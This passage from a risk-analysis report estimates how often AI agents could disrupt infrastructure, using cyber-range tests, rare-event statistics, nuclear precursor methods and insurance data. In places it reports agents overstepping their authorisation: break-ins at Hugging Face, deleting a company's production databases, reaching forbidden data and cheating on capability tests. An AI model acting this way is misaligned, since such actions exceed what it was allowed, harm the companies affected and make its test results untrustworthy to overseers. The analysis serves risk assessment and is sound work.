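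AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra had a 100% completion rate there. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened", and the router error and missing password protection may explain some of the gap in their results. That rate is not a sound estimate of the chance of breaking into a well-defended power company.

### Detection and active defenders

An agent that works undisturbed for 15 hours has an advantage that a real intruder may lack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares undefended simulated networks with ones in which an AI defender responds to the attack. The attacking agent took over both networks when they were undefended, including a technology company's with about 20 machines, but it did not reach its targets when there was a defender. Both networks already contained traces of an earlier intruder, so the experiment mainly measures what happens after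 a break-in.

Irregular's results suggest that models' ability to avoid detection has improved less than their other skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. If that difference holds outside tests, the risk of a successful attack may have risen less for a company that watches its network closely than for one that relies on keeping intruders out.

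Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, accepts that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if the defenders react in time. Many don't, as in the Medicare case. For a small water company without a night shift, an undefended range might be a fairly realistic test.

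### Tests on operational technology

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company that does commercial research. It consists of corporate, management and research networks, so a completed run provides no evidence about whether an agent could stop a turbine.

Cooling Tower is AISI's operational technology (OT) range. In April, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network before it reached any industrial equipment, so its failure is not evidence of how well it can handle that equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This is the most direct test result for infrastructure so far, but it comes from only ten runs of one model.

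A competition offers weaker evidence. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, entered an agent called CAI in a 48-hour industrial security contest run by Dragos, and it ranked in the top ten. The paper concentrates on analysing malware, examining network traffic and working out how programs function, which are as useful to defenders as to attackers. This ranking doesn't establish that the agent could disrupt a working plant. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

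None of these tests involved a live plant. A simulated controller can accept a harmful command without anything breaking, and it has no operator to notice a strange reading and switch to manual control. It also has no mechanical safety valves unless its designers include them. A completed run on Cooling Tower helps estimate how often an agent could reach and manipulate the controls, but estimating the size of the loss requires other evidence.

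### From test rates to field rates

Test rates of unauthorised actions are almost certainly higher than the average in ordinary use. AISI removed safeguards, chose difficult security tasks and, in the simulation, started from a record of failure. The July report states that AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. An analyst can allow for the difference by splitting field activity into kinds of run. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the rates at which agents overstep in them, then

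field rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

As an invented example, suppose that one run in 100,000 is a hard security task with open internet access, and that agents overstep in 8% of those. That adds 0.8 oversteps per million runs. If all other runs add one more per million, the total is about 1.8 per million. If hard security tasks were instead one run in 1,000, they would add 80 per million and the total would be about 81, which is 45 times as high. The July study gives some idea of how often agents overstep on such tasks, but nobody has published what share of runs they make up across the industry.

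Agents in real use may overstep in only a small share of runs and still do so many times, because companies and individuals run them far more often than AISI can. A test of a few dozen runs per model will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. According to Help Net Security, AISI also acknowledges that its method relies on earlier incidents and that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

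For directed attacks, it is harder to judge whether the tests overstate or understate what agents can do. The ranges lack defenders, and they may also overstate the models' abilities because some agents cheat. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and success achieved by exploiting the test itself would not carry over to a real network. A real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and gain initial access to the network.

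AISI regards its results as a minimum. It has found that agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, which a well-funded attacker can keep buying. Better supporting software or a person steering the agent could also raise the success rate. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which is required to estimate uplift. Real networks also contain old equipment and forgotten accounts, and Haigh suggests that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks.

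In one experiment, AISI had models look for weaknesses in its own live research platform rather than a simulation. Several found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had missed, and the most capable models combined flaws to reach data they were not supposed to see. Some models had the source code, which an outside attacker would often lack. But AISI is security-conscious, and an average water utility is unlikely to be better protected.

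Over time, safeguards become a weaker reason to discount the results, because people who run open-weight models on their own computers can remove the safeguards. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to attacks like the one on Zero Energy, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Haigh expects them to do so during 2027.

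AI-assisted attacks may already be causing outages in public services. Engadget mentions that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack. The article doesn't describe what the AI did, so we can't yet compare the case with results from cyber range tests.

Comparisons between models on the same range are more reliable than the success rates themselves. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both Astra models succeeded every time. All three faced the same router error and no defenders, so the results are strong evidence that attacking skill rose sharply within a few months. They can't be converted into a multiplier for losses, because Sol's success rate was zero and AISI has published no human result on the range to use as a baseline instead.

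## Estimating a rate from near misses and from few or no losses

No AI agent is known to have stopped a physical service. Dividing zero outages by the number of runs gives an estimated rate of zero, which is too low if an outage is possible. Medicine and the nuclear industry have had the same problem with rare accidents, and their methods could work for agents if developers published the necessary data.

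### An upper bound from a clean record

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula, usually called the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. For example, if a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication, the risk to patients could still be up to about 3%, so the surgeon can't tell them it is zero.

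The 3 comes from the chance of a clean record. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance that n trials pass without it is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

None of AISI's 122 runs on the open internet damaged infrastructure, so the upper bound is 3/122, or about 2.5% per run. At that rate, an organisation making 10,000 similar runs a year would expect about 250 damaging events. The true number could also be zero, so 122 runs are too few to give a useful estimate of the risk at that scale. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million runs without damage.

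A longer record gives a tighter bound. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If none of them stopped a service, the upper bound on the outage rate is 21 per million runs. The review found three break-ins, so the central estimate of the break-in rate is also 21 per million runs, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 62 per million.

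*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining upper bounds makes them too pessimistic. Suppose 100 runs have caused neither a water outage nor a power outage. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% for each, and adding the two gives 6%. But the rule can also be applied directly to an outage of either kind, and because the 100 runs caused none, that bound is only 3%. Adding the bounds for ten kinds of outage would overstate the limit tenfold.

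### How much depends on the prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the record with what the analyst believed beforehand. For rates, the usual choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which work as if the analyst had already seen a events in b runs. Its mean is a/b. If the number of new events follows a Poisson distribution, and k events occur in t new runs, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with mean

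(a + k) / (b + t)

Suppose two analysts assume that one in 20 unauthorised actions stops a service (an invented figure). The first starts from AISI's tests, in which agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. That implies half an outage, so a is 0.5 and b is 122. The second starts from Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,006 runs, which implies 0.15 outages. To give this prior the same weight of half an event, the second analyst scales up both numbers, so a is 0.5 and b is 470,000. The table gives their estimates after further runs without an outage.

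| New runs, none with an outage | Outages per million runs, starting from AISI | Outages per million runs, starting from Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,100 | 1.06 | 3,900 |
| 122 | 2,050 | 1.06 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 1.04 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.5 |

After 122 new runs, the first analyst would expect about 2,000 outages a year at a company that plans a million runs a year, and the second would expect one. At $5 million per outage, the expected annual loss is $10 billion by the first estimate and $5 million by the second. The first estimate is almost certainly too high for ordinary use, while the second could be too low for a company that lets agents work unsupervised on the open internet.

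After a million clean runs, the two analysts' estimates are close, but only because they chose the same a. With a long clean record, the estimate is roughly a/t, so an analyst who started with a = 1 would get about twice their rate, and more clean runs would not close the gap. The rule of three corresponds to a prior with a = 1 and b close to zero.

If a single outage occurred in the first 10,000 runs, the second analyst's estimate would rise only to about 3 per million. But that analyst's prior gave just a 1% chance of any outage so early, so it would be sensible to question the prior rather than just update it.

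### How the nuclear industry adds up near misses

Near misses contain information that a count of zero losses leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them since 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event that could have led to damage to a reactor's core. For each one, analysts enter the equipment failures into a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a fault went undiscovered but caused no incident, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

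An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for the year, of which 24 needed analysis. It lists 10 precursors, including one for which the plant had filed no report.

When operators prevent an accident, a precursor analysis still counts the chance that they could have failed. In 2010, a fire at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant cut off cooling to the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps, and staff restored it after 13 minutes. The analysis still assumed an 80% chance that they would fail to restore it in time, according to NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. In AISI's test, a volunteer refused an agent's malicious code. An analyst should likewise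 estimate how often a maintainer in that position would have accepted it.

The NRC then adds up the year's probabilities and divides by the number of reactor-years. In fiscal year 2012, the six precursors that began with an incident had probabilities between 9 in a million and 5 in 10,000, which sum to about 0.00098. Two undiscovered faults added at most 0.00002. The United States had about 104 reactors at the time, which gives roughly one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The plants' own risk models give the same order of magnitude, but the two estimates are not fully independent because the precursor analyses rely on similar models.

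The number of accidents that actually occurred is a more independent check. The probabilities of the significant precursors that the NRC lists for 1973 to 1979 sum to about 0.96, so one would expect about one accident in those years. There was one, Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because it was an actual accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates and the NRC calculated the probabilities afterwards.

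Two events account for nearly three-quarters of that 0.96. One was a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the other was an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. Hunter similarly finds that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. A sum of near misses can therefore depend mostly on how well analysts understood one or two of them.

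### Three invented agent cases

The same method can be applied to unauthorised actions by agents. All the cases and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Near miss | What would still have had to happen | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a water company's public data portal | It finds a route to a system the plant needs (2%), disrupts that system (10%), and staff can't keep the water running (25%) | 0.05% |
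| An agent gains administrator access at a company that supplies software to utilities | It alters the product (5%), the altered version reaches utilities that depend on it (20%), and they can't operate without it (30%) | 0.3% |
| An agent tries factory passwords on a pump controller, and none works | A password works (10%), the agent changes the pump's settings (40%), and neither alarms nor staff prevent an outage (25%) | 1% |

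Each percentage after the first applies only if the earlier steps have happened. The three results add up to 0.0135 expected outages. If these were all the near misses in a year, the rate would be about one outage every 74 years. An actual outage would count as 1 in the sum.

The pump controller contributes most of the frequency but little of the expected loss. Suppose an outage at one plant costs $5 million, while a faulty product that reaches many utilities costs $1 billion. The expected losses are then $2,500 for the portal, $3 million for the software supplier and $50,000 for the controller. An analyst who ranked near misses only by the chance of an outage would wrongly put the controller ahead of the software supplier.

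These results are sensitive to single judgements. If the chance that a factory password works were 50% instead of 10%, the expected number of outages would be four times as high. NRC analysts have detailed models of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often an agent inside an office network goes on to disrupt a plant. Tests such as AISI's Cooling Tower could provide data on only some of the steps.

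The NRC's programme also leaves out security-related reports. Its method was designed for faults and mistakes, which are not deliberately timed. An unauthorised action is close enough to an accident for the method to make sense. But in a directed attack, the intruder may stop on purpose and return later with a better plan, so the chance that one attempt would have gone further is only part of the risk.

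### Why a fixed ratio does not work

Counting near misses and dividing by a standard number would be a much easier way to estimate losses. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, proposed that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

Later data contradict a fixed ratio. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* finds that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes vary widely between studies of medication errors and of emergency department visits. In British road accidents, the proportions also change systematically.

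For AI agents, the estimated number of major losses would depend heavily on what counts as a near miss. Dividing by 300 gives about two major losses from the 698 reports of scheming that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected, but only 0.2 from the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger. Safeguards could also change the ratio. For example, a filter that blocks clumsy attacks but lets skilled ones through would reduce near misses far more than major losses, so assuming a constant ratio would make the system look safer than it was.

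Near misses can still help to predict losses even if the ratio between the two isn't fixed. ISHN's *The safety triangle* describes a study in which NIOSH, a US government institute, found that less severe events at a mine help to predict a later death there. By analogy, a developer whose agents often enter other people's systems is probably more likely to cause an outage than one whose agents rarely do. Precursor analysis doesn't need a fixed ratio because it gives each near miss its own probability of becoming a loss.

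### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but agent runs often share a cause or build on one another, as some did in AISI's test. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that these three and a later fourth all came from tests built by the same contractor. An analyst could therefore count the first three incidents as six runs, three break-ins or one faulty supplier.

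Dependence makes a clean record less reassuring. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If AISI's 122 runs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the upper bound would rise from 2.5% to about 9%. The group size and correlation are invented, but any positive correlation within groups would raise the bound. A thousand repeats of one task mostly measure how a model behaves on that task, so fewer runs spread over many tasks may be more informative.

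Precursor sums are more robust because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. If one flaw produced all three near misses in the example, the expected number of outages would still be 0.0135. The exceedance curve would change, since the outages would be more likely to happen together.

### Models that change every few months

Reactors stay in service for decades, whereas developers release new AI models several times a year, so an old model's record may be a poor guide to its successor. Old data can mislead even for reactors. The significant precursors from 1980 to mid-2024 add up to only about 0.06, compared with 0.96 for the seven years before, so an analyst who relied on data from the 1970s would have greatly overestimated the later risk.

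Analysts can give older data less weight. Suppose an older model caused three break-ins in 100,000 runs a year ago, and the current one has caused none in 20,000. Pooling the runs equally gives a rate of 25 break-ins per million runs. If data lose half their weight every six months, the older record counts as 0.75 break-ins in 25,000 runs, and the combined rate falls to about 17 per million. The weighting also widens the interval, because the estimate now relies on the equivalent of 45,000 runs instead of 120,000.

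Discounting older results works well when models improve gradually, but badly when they improve in jumps. No smooth weighting of GPT-5.6 Sol's results on AISI's Zero Energy range would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's perfect record there. For precursor analysis, it makes more sense to keep the old near misses and recalculate what a current model would have done next, ideally by replaying them in a simulation. An attempt that had a 1% chance of reaching the controls with last year's model might have a much higher chance now.

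### Exposure and rates per agent hour

If agent use grows quickly, incidents will increase even if agents become no more dangerous. A rate per hour accounts for changes in activity. The US Navy had 12 of its most serious aviation mishaps in fiscal year 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 10.8 (Naval Safety Command, 2026). The count was 11% above average, but the rate, 1.60 per 100,000 flight hours, was 21% above average because the Navy flew less.

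An analyst could calculate outages per million agent hours and multiply that rate by the hours forecast for next year. At a hypothetical rate of one outage per 10 million agent hours, the expected number of outages would rise from one to eight if agents worked 10 million hours this year and 80 million next year. Multiplying this year's outage count by the average cost per outage would ignore that growth in hours.

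Hours are a better unit than runs because one run may last a minute and another two days. But an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet creates little risk for a power company, and a faster model can attempt more in the same hour. The most useful denominator is probably the number of hours in which agents had internet access or credentials for an operator's systems.

The choice of denominator can matter more than the number of incidents. Three break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 selected runs give a rate of one in 47,000. Four incidents in the 481 million transcripts of its later search give a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower. The first rate is per run and the second is per transcript, and most of those transcripts probably came from work in which a break-in was very unlikely. Each rate can be correct for its own population, but neither is the rate for agents working near infrastructure.

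### What developers would need to publish

Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs is more useful than OpenAI's statement that it searched "billions" of runs, because an outsider can calculate a rate from it. For estimates of infrastructure losses, developers would need to publish:

- Runs and agent hours per month for each model version, split by kind of task, internet access and whether safeguards were on.
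- How many of those runs they searched for unauthorised actions, and what share of known cases the search finds. A developer can measure this by planting artificial incidents in its logs. If the search finds 60% of them, three real incidents suggest a true total of about five.
- Every intrusion and serious attempt, grouped by cause, with the dates on which it began and came to light.
- How far the agent got, and whether a person, a technical barrier or the end of the run stopped it.

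Other industries already publish data like these. BTS's *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists reports on failures of safety equipment at offshore oil and gas wells, along with estimates of how many components are in use. The NRC keeps all its precursors in a searchable public database, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Nuclear plants must report these events and have 30 days to comment on the NRC's analysis before it becomes final.

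Developers may know that an agent reached a pump controller, but only the water company knows whether a changed setting would have emptied a tank or set off an alarm. Infrastructure operators would have to estimate those last steps, and many would be reluctant to describe their weak points in public. Developers may also regard total agent hours as a trade secret. They could publish rates and let a regulator check the totals in confidence, but outside analysts would still need an estimate of total hours to turn those rates into an expected annual loss.

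## Disaster scenarios and insurance prices

Insurers have to prepare for cyberattacks larger than any on record, because such an attack could bankrupt them. They commission studies of hypothetical disasters, and they pay investors to take on part of the risk. Both produce figures for such losses, but the main published ones predate the agent incidents of 2026.

### An imagined attack on the US grid

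*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical blackout across 15 US states and Washington, DC. An unidentified group hires programmers who understand the electricity industry. The programmers spend months studying the grid, get malware into more than 100 sites and leave it dormant. One day in July, the malware damages 50 generators, about 7% of the region's large ones. The failures spread until 93 million people have no power.

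About half of the affected area has electricity again within three days, but some places go without it for two weeks. The delay is partly due to physical damage, but the power companies also keep undamaged generators offline because they don't know what wrecked the others and want to avoid losing more.

The researchers first estimate what the missing electricity would cost each part of the economy, for a total of $61 billion. Wholesale and retail trade loses the most ($14 billion), while electricity and gas suppliers lose less than $0.5 billion. The researchers then use a model of the US economy, assuming that exports from the region stop and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half during the outage, and that market confidence falls by 5%. Over five years, GDP is $243 billion lower than it would have been. Two more severe versions of the scenario have longer outages.

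| Version | Generators damaged | Average time without power | Direct loss | GDP lost over five years | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71 billion |

The direct loss is about $16 billion per day of outage in every version of the scenario, even though Lloyd's writes that each additional day should cost less. The GDP loss is four to almost five times the direct loss, partly because the researchers assume a fall in confidence, which they raise to 10% and then 20% in the longer outages. No blackout of this size has happened, so nobody can check those percentages.

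The choice of measure also explains most of the gap between the Lloyd's study and GovAI's rule of thumb that a week-long blackout for 100 million people does $100 billion of damage. GovAI's figure is about $140 per person per day, compared with about $170 for Lloyd's direct loss and about $690 for its GDP loss.

Insurers would pay about 9% of the GDP loss in the mildest version of the scenario. Most of the claims would come from companies outside the electricity industry, including $6.8 billion from firms that lose power and are insured against a supplier's failure. Damage to the generators would account for only $0.6 billion.

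### From a conditional loss to a yearly loss

The $243 billion is the loss if the attack happens. The expected annual loss is that figure multiplied by the probability of the attack in a year. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and stresses that it isn't a prediction, but places it "within the benchmark return period of 1:200", the standard for events that insurers must be able to survive.

A return period of 200 years means a 0.5% chance of an event each year, and about a 5% chance of at least one in the next ten years. If the probability of the mildest version is exactly 0.5%, it adds about $1.2 billion a year to expected losses ($243 billion × 0.5%), compared with $243 million if the return period is 1,000 years. The word "within" suggests that Lloyd's considers the attack at least as likely as one in 200 a year, but a regulatory benchmark is a broad category and a poor substitute for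 an estimate of frequency.

Even $1.2 billion is small compared with the cost of everyday power cuts, which is about $96 billion a year for the US economy according to an estimate cited by Lloyd's. Interruptions of five minutes or less account for two-thirds of that. A grid attack matters to insurers mainly because all the losses would occur at once.

The 0.5% annual probability also assumes attackers with the capabilities of 2015. Lloyd's argues that attackers need expertise and resources, which makes large cyberattacks hard to scale, and that they risk being caught. If AI agents can supply some of the expertise, large attacks should be more frequent. Doubling the frequency would raise the expected loss to $2.4 billion a year if the damage from each attack stayed the same.

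Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge centre later modelled an attack on a major payments system. Their headline figure, a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, is a weighted average across three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. A note to the announcement gives the expected loss as $140 billion, 4% of the headline figure.

The probabilities of the three severities are 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. The arithmetic is consistent, since they sum to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is about $138 billion. But Lloyd's is inconsistent about the time period. It describes these as probabilities over the next five years, but also labels them as 1-in-30, 1-in-200 and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make them yearly probabilities. The expected loss is about $28 billion a year on the first reading and $138 billion a year on the second. The Record's *Lloyd's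 of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* gives both the 3.3% and the 1-in-30-year label, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

More than half of the $138 billion expected loss comes from the mildest version of the scenario. The $16 trillion version contributes only about $19 billion because Lloyd's puts its probability at 0.12%. If the true probability were 1%, that version would contribute $160 billion, more than the current total.

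Lloyd's has a commercial interest in both studies. Insurers place over a fifth of the world's cyber premiums through its market, and the studies promote insurance as part of the answer. Lloyd's therefore has a reason to choose alarming events, though its members would also lose money if they underestimated the risk. The 2015 study did not model an attack that would lead the US government to cover insurers' costs, because the researchers wanted to examine private policies.

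### A bad year without a named disaster

Dragos' *2025 OT Security Financial Risk Report* (2025) estimates that incidents involving operational technology (OT) would put $329.5 billion at risk worldwide in a year so bad that it has a one in 250 (0.4%) chance of occurring. The figure covers a whole year instead of one event. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did the modelling, which Dragos says used a decade of breach and claims data and tens of thousands of simulations. The simulations show what the model's assumptions imply, but they don't add observations of catastrophes.

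Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns* sets out four of the results:

| Losses counted | Average year | 1-in-250 year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with business interruption claims | $12.7 billion | $172.4 billion |
| All OT incidents, including indirect costs | $31.1 billion | $329.5 billion |

*Dragos 2025 OT Security Financial Risk Report* (2025), an announcement on Automation.com, describes $31.1 billion as the risk in a "typical year". This figure is the expected annual loss if it is a mean, but "typical" could also refer to a median.

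The $329.5 billion figure is a one-in-250-year loss, meaning that in one year out of 250 the loss should be at least that large. Dragos's announcement and Reed Smith (2025), a law firm that advises policyholders, both present it as a worst case, but losses could be larger. These years contribute at least $1.3 billion to the average annual loss ($329.5 billion × 0.4%), and more if some of them are much worse.

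The average looks high compared with the public record. It equals about 12 attacks on the scale of the one on Jaguar Land Rover, the costliest in Ginter and colleagues' count for 2025. Part of the gap could be because Marsh McLennan's claims data include incidents that never became public, and because the model includes precautionary shutdowns and supply chain losses. The wording may also explain some of it, since money "at risk" isn't always money that a company expects to lose.

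SecureWorld reports that the $329.5 billion estimate excludes warfare, espionage and pre-positioning, in which attackers gain access to a system and keep that access for later use. These exclusions are important when estimating losses from a catastrophic attack on a power grid. State groups already have such access to some US infrastructure.

The report recommends network monitoring, which Dragos sells. Help Net Security points out that the claims data are independent of Dragos, which makes the estimate more credible than one based on a vendor's own incidents. The two sponsors' studies still share some expertise, since the 2015 Lloyd's study lists Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, among its outside reviewers and contributors.

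The table converts each headline loss into a yearly figure.

| Headline loss | Stated probability | Contribution to expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid attack, mildest version, $243 billion | 0.5% a year, if exactly 1 in 200 | $1.2 billion |
| Payments attack, $3.5 trillion | 3.94%, over either one year or five | $138 billion or $28 billion |
| 1-in-250 year for OT, $329.5 billion | 0.4% a year | At least $1.3 billion |

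The rows can't be meaningfully added because they cover different places and kinds of loss, and the payments scenario counts lost GDP worldwide over five years. Each row also describes only one way a large loss could happen. A different malware attack or a failure at a cloud company could cost just as much, so a loss of that size is more likely than any single scenario that would cause it.

### What the price of a cyber bond reveals

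A catastrophe bond transfers some of an insurer's risk to investors. The investors put up money for a few years, and if a catastrophe costs the insurer more than an agreed amount, the insurer keeps some or all of that money. Otherwise, the investors get it back at the end. For taking this risk, they receive a yearly payment called the spread. Unlike a scenario study, a bond requires people to stake their own money on their view of the risk.

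In December 2025, the insurer Beazley raised $300 million with a bond that covers cyber losses until the end of 2028. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms of the bond's three classes. The probabilities come from the offer to investors, and the modelling company RMS, part of Moody's, did the risk analysis for that offer.

| Class | Part of Beazley's loss from one event | Yearly chance that investors lose money | Expected loss per year | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
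|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

The third column gives three points on an exceedance curve for Beazley. In the model, the annual probability that a single event costs Beazley more than $500 million is 2.33%, and the probability that one costs it more than $1 billion is 0.98%. Doubling the loss threshold therefore divides the probability by about 2.4, which corresponds to a Pareto tail index of about 1.25. A tail this heavy makes averages from short records unreliable. But the index describes a model's output, and Beazley's policy limits affect it.

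Investors in Class A put up $140 million and receive $9.8 million a year, a 7% spread. Their average loss under the model is about $1.1 million a year. They may require the other $8.7 million because they distrust the model, or because they dislike the chance of losing everything at once. The price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 7% spread does not imply a 7% chance of a catastrophe.

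Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* reports that the cyber bonds of late 2025 paid about 6.5 times their expected loss, while all catastrophe bonds issued that quarter paid 2.4 times. If the Class A investors wanted only the general market's multiple, their 7% spread would imply an expected loss of 2.9%, about three and a half times the model's figure. Investors usually want a higher multiple for rarer losses, so this calculation exaggerates the gap between the two estimates. Artemis finds that cyber bonds still pay noticeably more than property bonds with similar expected losses.

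The premium for cyber risk has fallen quickly. Beazley's 2024 bonds paid an average of 10.7 times their expected loss, compared with 6.8 for the new one. Gallagher Securities, a broker that arranged Beazley's latest deal, says the extra payment for a new kind of risk has disappeared. But the rating agency AM Best concludes in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* that the payment has shrunk but may not have gone completely. AM Best also credits the two insurers' openness about their models and portfolios, which could lower the price even if investors thought the risk was unchanged.

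### Losses that the bonds leave out

Beazley's bond pays according to Beazley's insured losses. If Beazley's policies exclude an event, the bond doesn't pay for it either, so the bond's price doesn't reflect the risk of that event. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and the failure of public infrastructure, such as the power grid or the telephone network. A successful attack by a foreign state on a power company could fall under both exclusions.

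The insurer may struggle to prove that a state was responsible. In the Lloyd's scenario, suspicion falls on a few hostile countries, but investigators never identify the attackers. Who pays could then depend on court cases that last for years. A price set in advance reflects investors' guesses about both the attack and those cases.

The bonds also provide little information about companies and households without cyber insurance. AM Best notes that few buy it, partly because it isn't mandatory and partly because many may not understand their exposure. If a water company's customers lose a day's wages during an outage, those wages don't appear in Beazley's claims unless someone has insured them.

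Some bonds have a broader trigger. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, lists a Swiss Re bond from December 2023 that pays out according to an index of losses across the industry. Such a bond provides more information about the whole insured market, but none about uninsured losses. Prices could also become harder to interpret. Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) quotes Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, as saying that sponsors increasingly combine property catastrophe and cyber risks in one contract. An analyst would have to estimate how much of the spread compensates investors for hurricane risk.

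The cyber bond market is also small. AM Best puts the total capacity of the main type of publicly marketed cyber bonds at $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, about 6% of the insurance claims in the mildest version of the Lloyd's grid attack scenario.

### How insurers changed their policies in 2026

General liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, reports that since 1 January 2026 the standard form used across most of the United States has let insurers exclude generative AI, and that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. The main exclusion, CG 40 47, applies to injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). If a water company's AI agent chose the wrong chemical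 dose and customers fell ill, the company might have to pay the claims itself.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers have added clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. However, the limit for AI claims can be much lower than the policy's overall limit. In the magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

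*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026), a Reuters report, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording after the agent incidents of summer 2026. Companies don't know whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker, or who is liable for what it does. Beazley's review is a reason for caution about its bond, which it sold seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

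A cyber insurance policy may not pay if the agent that caused the damage had authorized access, because these policies are generally written to cover break-ins. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production databases used a valid access token with too many permissions, so there was no break-in and such a policy might not have covered the loss. A grid operator whose own agent switched off the wrong equipment could have the same problem. Some cyber policies also insure accidental system failures and would be more likely to pay.

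An unauthorised action against another company looks more like an ordinary intrusion. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents access, and from its side the event closely resembled an attack by a person. Even so, a law firm's article on Mondaq describes coverage as far from clear, because insurers didn't draft existing policies for fully autonomous systems. A claim against the company running the agents would fall under liability insurance, where AI exclusions are becoming more common.

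If insurers reject a claim or exclude a risk, the resulting loss may never appear in the claims databases that analysts will later use. A fall in insured AI losses after 2026 could therefore mean that insurers had stopped covering them.

The cyber insurer Coalition expects AI attacks to push up ordinary claims, and possibly premiums, as email fraud and other financial fraud become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). This is relevant to the cost of cybercrime but provides little evidence about how often power stations will shut down.

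### Whether calm prices mean low risk

Cyber insurance has been profitable enough to attract more competitors. *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* (Uddagiri) describes lower prices and broader terms across most of the market in 2026. One could argue that insurers and bond investors would charge more if AI agents were about to cause catastrophic losses, because they would have to cover those losses.

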